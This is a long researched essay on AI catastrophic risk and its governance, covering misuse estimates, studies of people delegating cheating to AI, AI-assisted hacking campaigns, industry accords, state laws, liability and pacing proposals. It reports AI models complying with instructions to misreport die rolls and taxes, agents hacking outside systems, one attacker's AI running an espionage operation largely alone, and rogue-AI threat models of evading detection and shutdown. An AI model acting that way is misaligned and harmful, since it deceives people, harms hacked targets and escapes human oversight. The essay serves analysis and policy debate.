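100 × 0.01 = 1 a year.

The probability of at least one attack in a year rises from about 1 percent to about 63 percent, even though no one has become more willing to kill.

AI companies can count their users, but nobody knows the other numbers. Surveys can't establish how many people would kill on this scale, because those who would do it have strong reasons to lie and some who say they would don't mean it. There have been too few attempts to reliably estimate the chance of success without AI. The chance with AI is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how good the models are, how well their safeguards work and what else an attacker needs.

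These gaps make the estimate very uncertain. If the share of willing people and their chance of success with AI could each be ten times higher or lower, the expected number of attacks could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 a year. The top of that range, about two attacks a week, is absurdly high, while the bottom is the same as the figure without AI.

The calculation also treats all 100 people as equally able to use the help. Suppose only five of them have the training and equipment to benefit, and the other 95 stay at 0.01 percent. The expected number of attacks is then about 0.06 a year, or one every 17 years. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI turns beginners into competent attackers or only makes competent people better. Anthropic's capability thresholds distinguish these two cases for the same reason.

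### Letting a machine do the cheating

Some ways of using AI may also increase the number of people willing to cause harm, and there is good evidence that they do so for minor dishonesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) asked 597 people in the United States to report ten die rolls that they saw on a screen. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents, so they could gain four cents by reporting a 2 as a 6.

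People in one group reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these people instructed the machine.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for what the machine should report for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data, honest or dishonest, to train the machine | about 50% |
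| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the groups with a machine could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone have the AI cheat without spelling out the lie, as they would by writing "if the die shows 2, report 6". A manager who gives an AI system a sales target without asking how the system will meet it is in a similar position. The paper mentions a ride-sharing algorithm, told to maximise profit, that urged drivers to move to create an artificial shortage and raise fares.

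The figure for the dial probably overstates how dishonest people are. Only the setting at the accurate end of the dial's seven counted as honest, so anyone who chose a setting in between the two ends counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, adds that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible.

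A later study found no clear difference in how often people asked a human agent and an AI model to cheat. Its 390 participants wrote instructions for both in plain language. In a task where participants declared earnings for tax, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent.

The human and AI agents differed much more. When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, 42 percent of human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied in 93 percent of attempts. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. Human agents who refused gave up a bonus for following instructions. The most effective way to make the AI models refuse was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

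Nobody in the die-roll studies could earn more than 60 cents by cheating, and people who would lie about a die roll generally would not poison a city. The findings on willingness to cheat therefore bear mostly on fraud and tax evasion by otherwise ordinary people. The findings on AI models' compliance may matter for worse crimes, because a compliant model could replace a human accomplice who might refuse, as an officer might refuse to join a coup. But the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers train models to resist requests for help making weapons much more firmly than requests to misreport a die roll.

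### What attackers are doing with AI

Serious misuse of AI is best documented in hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much the AI contributed, and how much damage the user did or could have done. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

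Part of this rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose accounts with detailed enough records, which may not be typical, and the score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack worked. The users' requests are perhaps more informative. Most attackers were still using AI to prepare. About 69 percent wanted help building tools, mostly malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 used AI to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had the highest average risk scores.

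The study also partly supports the fear that AI can substitute for skill. Users' technical ability correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The most dangerous user, who ran an espionage campaign that Guru and colleagues rated at the maximum of 100, used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users each did. The difference was that this attacker had built software that let the AI carry out most of the operation by itself.

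By autumn 2026 this way of working had spread. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The attackers combined software that security experts had designed to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These systems work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but the NCSC found that they exploited only familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

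Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal information in the first half of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had reported 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year and 303 in September, so the daily rate in early October was about five times September's. Xinhua doesn't connect the rise with AI, but Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. The timing fits the British findings, but breach reports can also jump when hackers find a flaw in one widely used product, so we can't tell from these counts how much of the rise AI caused.

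On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting governments, police forces and other critical organisations around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It didn't identify the attackers. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the bureau gave no count of incidents. The warning is therefore good evidence that people are using AI in such attacks, but little evidence of how often.

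None of these figures separates attackers by motive. Criminals and state-backed groups use some of the same software. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that hostile governments were behind most of the nationally significant incidents in Britain. Criminals can sell stolen personal data or use it for blackmail, so money was probably the motive for many of the other incidents.

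Crime for profit is common enough for researchers to track its growth, but mass-casualty attacks by private groups are too rare for that. None of the reports above describes an attempt to kill large numbers of people, but they cover hacking and would probably not include someone working on a pathogen. Suppose such attacks happen once every 30 years on average and AI doubles the rate. There would still be about an even chance of no attack in the next ten years, so counting attacks wouldn't quickly reveal the increase.

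### One mistaken release can be enough

The developers of the open models that hackers now use presumably meant no harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how well-meaning people can end up releasing something dangerous. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good. Each makes its own judgement, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

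1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

If each of 20 developers independently had a 5 percent chance of going ahead with something harmful, the chance that at least one would is 64 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. Their example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits later devastated large areas of farmland.

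Nobody in this model is greedy or afraid of a rival, so ending the race between AI companies would not solve the problem. A race would presumably make it worse by giving each developer an incentive to believe that its AI is safe.

The 40 percent figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently, but developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten relied on a single flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a bad release would stay at 5 percent. The actual chance is probably between 5 and 40 percent, if 5 percent is a sensible figure for one developer. Also, once one developer has published a dangerous model, the others may decide that publishing theirs adds little harm, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause about careless rivals.

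The argument applies most strongly to open-weight models. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can ban users, add safeguards or withdraw the model when it discovers a mistake, but it can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded. One of the hacking tools shows how hard it is to undo a release. Its makers released it openly in July 2026, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a search of internet records up to 24 November that found 8,427 control pages for the tool, of which 7,596 first appeared after it left GitHub. Some of these pages belonged to researchers and security teams.

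Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act independently should hold back more than their own judgement recommends. A developer deciding whether to publish could ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same question and decided against it. In one of their examples, estimates of the benefit are typically off by 1, and a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 1. The group can also decide together. In 1974 American biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the dangers, and they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year.

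If an agreement needs everyone's consent, the member most pessimistic about it can block it. A common rule on AI could therefore fail because one country or company misjudged it.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, rejects the advice on these grounds. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good.

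Open models also benefit the security teams and independent researchers who use them. For most models, these benefits may well outweigh the harm. The case for deferring to others is much stronger for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because nobody could recall the model once its release proved to be a mistake.

### What still holds attackers back

A sceptic can point out that intent and a capable AI assistant aren't enough for a biological or chemical attack, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A model that explains the theory provides only part of the skill and none of the materials or equipment. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge don't establish how much its models would help an attacker in practice.

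The autumn's hacking reports also partly support the sceptic. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw, and the automated attacks were "noisy", meaning easy to detect, at least for now. AI also helps defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of weaknesses being discovered.

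But skill is becoming less of an obstacle in hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to install security fixes within hours, which many will struggle to do. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable. How soon criminals get the same ability depends partly on who can use the best models and how soon cheaper ones catch up.

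Hacking consists almost entirely of skill and labour, and AI supplies both. Biological attacks also require physical work that a chatbot can't do, so growth in hacking is weak evidence that they will follow. That obstacle would shrink if an attacker could pay a commercial laboratory to do the work without revealing its purpose, so the risk depends heavily on how carefully laboratories check their customers and orders.

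## Who checks the developers, and how well?

A check on an AI developer works only if somebody learns of a danger in time and can either stop the company or penalize it for going ahead. Often the people who know can't do either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The employees who saw the danger evidently couldn't stop the work, and the public learned of their warnings only after the harm.

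### The White House accord

On the day that report appeared, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

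The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company acts on them.

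So most of the information goes to the company's own directors, who also have the main power to say no. That power can be weak. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it and did not cite a particular safety dispute. Still, directors who remember that week may hesitate to overrule a chief executive whom staff and investors want to keep.

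Auditors have a reason to be lenient with companies that hire and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution as just under the legal limit when it was actually above the limit. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution. Auditors of AI developers have more room for leniency, because they have no instrument that measures misalignment, as pollution auditors have for smoke.

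Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might be sued for deceiving consumers, but only if someone found out. Gan estimated that the accord could reduce risk without slowing the race, assuming that companies do spend more on safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

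Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let a centre in the Commerce Department evaluate new systems before release. In August the White House took several companies through its own framework for vetting frontier models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Secrecy makes sense for test questions that could teach someone to make a weapon. But outsiders can't judge whether the tests are strict, or whether officials ignored a bad result, unless they know what counts as failing.

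### A mandatory alternative

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms that a bill to require safety reviews failed in the Senate on the day of the accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted, so we don't know how many senators would have supported the bill.

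Warner's bill would have given people outside the companies information and power. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

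Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". An official who can block a model might do so to punish a company or help its rival. One federal court found that the government's treatment of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, which is a reason to take this worry seriously. A right to appeal in court would reduce the risk of abuse, but it could also let a company keep a dangerous model running during the case. Cruz also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing "patchwork" of state laws, and he spoke of a race with China.

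Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies about to make some of the largest share sales in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

Some Republicans want binding rules too. Josh Hawley supports mandatory testing of frontier models for national security reasons. Earlier in September, John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for an AI Emergency Button Act and failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that went further. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety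 talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. This may help a bill like Warner's, but Trump could veto it.

### What existing laws require

California, New York and the European Union have already passed laws on frontier models. The table gives their main provisions for the largest developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
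|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents |
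| Who gets the information | The public, and the state's emergency office | The public, and a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Who can stop a model | No regulator | No regulator | The Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

The two state laws mostly require companies to be open. Each company writes its own safety framework, so a company with low standards can comply by meeting those standards. But the frameworks are published, so critics can compare them with the company's conduct, and prosecutors can act if the company breaks its published rules. SB 53 also covers some of the danger before release by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.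 The European law gives regulators much stronger powers, but it applies to models on the European market and may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

The state fines are tiny for the companies concerned. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If it could save $100 million by skipping a required test, and had an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $200 million for skipping the test to lose money on average. The European maximum for this company would be $1.5 billion, well above that threshold. The state fines can add up over several violations, and a public case might also drive away customers, but neither is likely to make up the difference.

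Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company supported several of the state laws but no longer thinks transparency is enough. The company opposes any federal law that would override the state laws unless it is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

### Paying for the damage

Lawsuits against AI developers don't require a specialist AI regulator. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies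 for the whole industry.

Such cases can also uncover information, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. A company that expects to pay for harm to its users also has a reason to prevent that harm.

This reasoning breaks down when the harm is larger than the company. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a value of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose a company worth that much might cause a disaster costing $14 trillion, a little less than the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States. A precaution costing $5 billion would lower the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected savings are

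for society: 0.001 × $14 trillion = $14 billion

for the company: 0.001 × $1.4 trillion = $1.4 billion.

The precaution is well worth its price for society, but the company's owners would lose $3.6 billion by paying for it. Their calculation would be the same if the disaster were ten times worse, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. This weakness of damages, which Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, arises even if courts work perfectly and every victim wins.

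Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer that might have to pay would want to inspect the company first. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and Tan's proposal to collect a deposit before deployment has the same limit. Nuclear power presents a similar problem, and governments license reactors in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

Courts are also slow and require proof. If an attacker used models from three companies and an open model to prepare a crime, victims might struggle to show which company's carelessness contributed to it.

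Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI safety law should not excuse them. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Mowshowitz agrees, and considers liability vital but insufficient on its own.

### Employees who object

Staff often know about a danger long before a regulator or a court does. They can warn people, but they risk their jobs.

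On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

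Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A frontier developer should protect some secrets, such as security weaknesses that a thief could use, and concern for safety doesn't entitle an employee to reveal all of them. But colleagues who aren't sure what they're allowed to share may now tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly. That matters for the accord, because an outside auditor depends heavily on employees to explain where the problems are.

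SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR might not qualify. These protections don't cover most engineers and product staff, because they don't work on critical safety risks, although California's general whistleblower protections may help them.

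Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Employees may also stay silent to protect their finances. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Even without such a clause, employees who own shares lose money if their warnings lower the share price.

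### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The first would require a company to assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. The state laws rely more on reports at a model's release.

The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations those agencies license. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

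Under Amodei's third principle, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. They could notice problems that never appear in official reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to bank supervisors. But banking shows that access isn't enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough.

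The fourth principle would limit the speed of self-improvement. A company that finished a model significantly more capable than existing ones would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. This would give people time to test the model before it influenced later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and still allows safety and security work during the wait.

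Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time this would gain:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer period rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are presumably modest because researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Companies might also divide one large advance into several small ones, none "significant" enough to start the waiting period. And somebody would have to decide whether each experiment improved capabilities or safety, when many do both.

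The last principle would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without comparable progress in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because a cap might be easier to check.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice. Supporters can therefore claim benefits that no actual rule would bring, while opponents attack rules that nobody has proposed. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, perhaps after more incidents, and warns that they will adopt a flawed policy if nobody has worked out a better one.

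### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measurement

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day Amodei published his. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

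Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of two words, and suppose that a model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.125 before seeing them. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

1 / √(0.5 × 0.125) = 1 / 0.25 = 4.

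The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power and data in pretraining.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised serious objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could stop pretraining and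 put its chips into reinforcement learning instead. The model would become more dangerous while staying within the limit, and this kind of training can also teach it to cheat.

A developer could also make its model worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its other skills alone. Inspectors could keep the passages secret, but skill at predicting text would still be an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. A combination of tests would be harder to evade, although companies would argue over how much weight each test deserved.

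Neither company's proposal binds developers abroad. Britain hopes to start addressing this when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announces plans for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a useful place to negotiate because it includes the United States and China. But it can't fine its members or inspect their data centres, so countries would have to put any promises into their own laws. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

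### Why competition law gets in the way

If two developers would both be safer going slowly, they could agree to do so. But American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks a lot like one. Executives who break this law can go to prison, and companies can owe their victims three times their losses.

The agreement may be illegal even if its motive is good. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, saying that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". On this reasoning, developers can't defend an agreement just by arguing that competition in AI is dangerous.

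Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on safety standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise agree on a low safety standard and present it as responsible.

Many useful kinds of cooperation are probably legal. Companies can usually warn each other about security threats, and the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. A company that pauses on its own, as Anthropic did in November, isn't making an agreement. The legal risk grows as talks move from how to test a model to when anyone may release it, and agreements about release would do the most to slow a race.

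Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It is probably safer for the government to set the limit itself, because that avoids the antitrust problem and lets officials consider the interests of people outside the companies.

### Rules that suit the leaders

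When the largest companies ask for regulation, critics suspect them of trying to keep out competitors through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people have accused Anthropic of this.

Rules can protect large companies even when no company has secretly influenced them. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on them, while a startup with $100 million in revenue spends half. The established companies also have the staff and political contacts to shape the details of the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Altman met congressional leaders the same week.

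Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's principles exempt companies far from the frontier. Such exemptions protect a new company while it is small, but not once it can compete with the leaders.

Whether a limit helps the leader also depends on its design. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier delays the leader while its rivals catch up. A ban on exceeding a set level of capability does the same, because followers can keep advancing until they reach it. But capping each company's computing power at its present level would preserve the existing ranking. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced his principles and the six-week delay, according to Parekh. Investors apparently didn't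 expect these plans to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would probably prefer a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and existing liability to stay in place. Lifland, who wants a far stricter policy than Anthropic does, also supports several of the same rules, so they can't all be just ways to protect Anthropic.

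Self-interest can affect opponents of regulation too. Parekh writes that the heads of several AI companies took only hours to endorse Amodei's first call for a slowdown, while Huang dissented. Huang's company, NVIDIA, sells the chips that a faster race would use.

The accord may be more open to capture than a law like Warner's. Its signatories are to meet and set the industry's standards, and the text says governments might eventually turn its measures into laws. Smaller developers and people who might be harmed didn't sign it. If Congress later copied the standards without much outside scrutiny, the companies would have written the rules for their own inspection.

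## How does this differ from the fear of accidents and rogue AI?

A large fine may deter a company from skipping a safety test, but it does nothing about an attacker who has already downloaded an open model, or about an AI system that people can no longer switch off. The best remedy therefore depends on which threats deserve the most weight.

| Threat model | Who acts | Is the harm intended? | What the AI must be able to do | Evidence so far | Main remedy |
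|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An attacker, or a plotter in a government or company | Yes | Supply skill or labour that the person lacks | Strong for hacking and fraud, weak for mass killing | Limit access, watch for abuse, strengthen defences |
| Reckless development | Companies and governments that want a gain or fear a rival | No, but they accept the risk | Cause serious harm if people use it too early | Relaxed promises and hurried training, but motives are hard to prove | Liability for the greedy, a common rule for the fearful |
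| Accident | People who make a mistake | No | Very little, if it has an important job | Many ordinary failures | Testing, better design, backups |
| Rogue AI | The AI system | Not by any person | Plan, avoid detection and defeat attempts to stop it | Agents have hacked outside systems, but nobody has reported a lasting escape | Alignment research, containment, or not building it |
| Gradual loss of influence | Almost everyone, a little at a time | No | Do most human work well and cheaply | Mostly argument and historical comparison | Protect people's power over institutions |

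The incentive claim covers the first two rows, but incentives can also contribute to the other three, for example when a company rushes out a misaligned model. Researchers disagree about how much the human part matters in such cases.

### A person with AI could do it sooner

In May 2023, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), arguing that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do it, and much earlier.

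A person could use AI to carry out an attack before AI could do so alone. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and AI can do six of them. A person who can do the other four can already carry out the attack with AI's help, while an AI system acting alone would have to be able to do all ten.

Lazar and colleagues also think the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gain wealth and power. The executives who signed the statement were well placed to do this, and rules against future rogue systems might strengthen their position. Lazar and colleagues wanted governments to deal first with harms that AI was already causing, and to ask whether a democratic majority wanted extremely powerful AI at all.

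The argument is strong for crimes that many people want to commit, such as fraud, but weaker for extinction, because almost nobody wants everyone to die. A long time could pass between someone becoming able to cause extinction with AI's help and anyone trying to, and in the meantime an AI system might become able to do it alone.

It also assumes that malicious people can use a system before it can cause harm on its own. But a model that its developer uses only internally can do damage before any malicious person has access to it, as happened in Australia in June 2026.

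### If nobody can align superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI developers' motives would not affect the outcome. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they can't choose a system's goals precisely. A system far more intelligent than people would probably end up with goals that human survival wouldn't help it achieve, and it would have uses for the resources people need. If the first attempt failed, nobody would be left to try again.

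The race model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. If even the most careful team had only a 1 percent chance of success, ending the race would reduce the risk of disaster from 100 percent to 99 percent at best.

Motives would still affect whether anyone builds superintelligence. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, asks why people would build something that would kill them too. One answer is that an engineer who quits barely changes the odds, because the company or its rivals will carry on, while one who stays can earn a six- or seven-figure salary. Elon Musk said similarly in 2025 that AI was coming whatever he did and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

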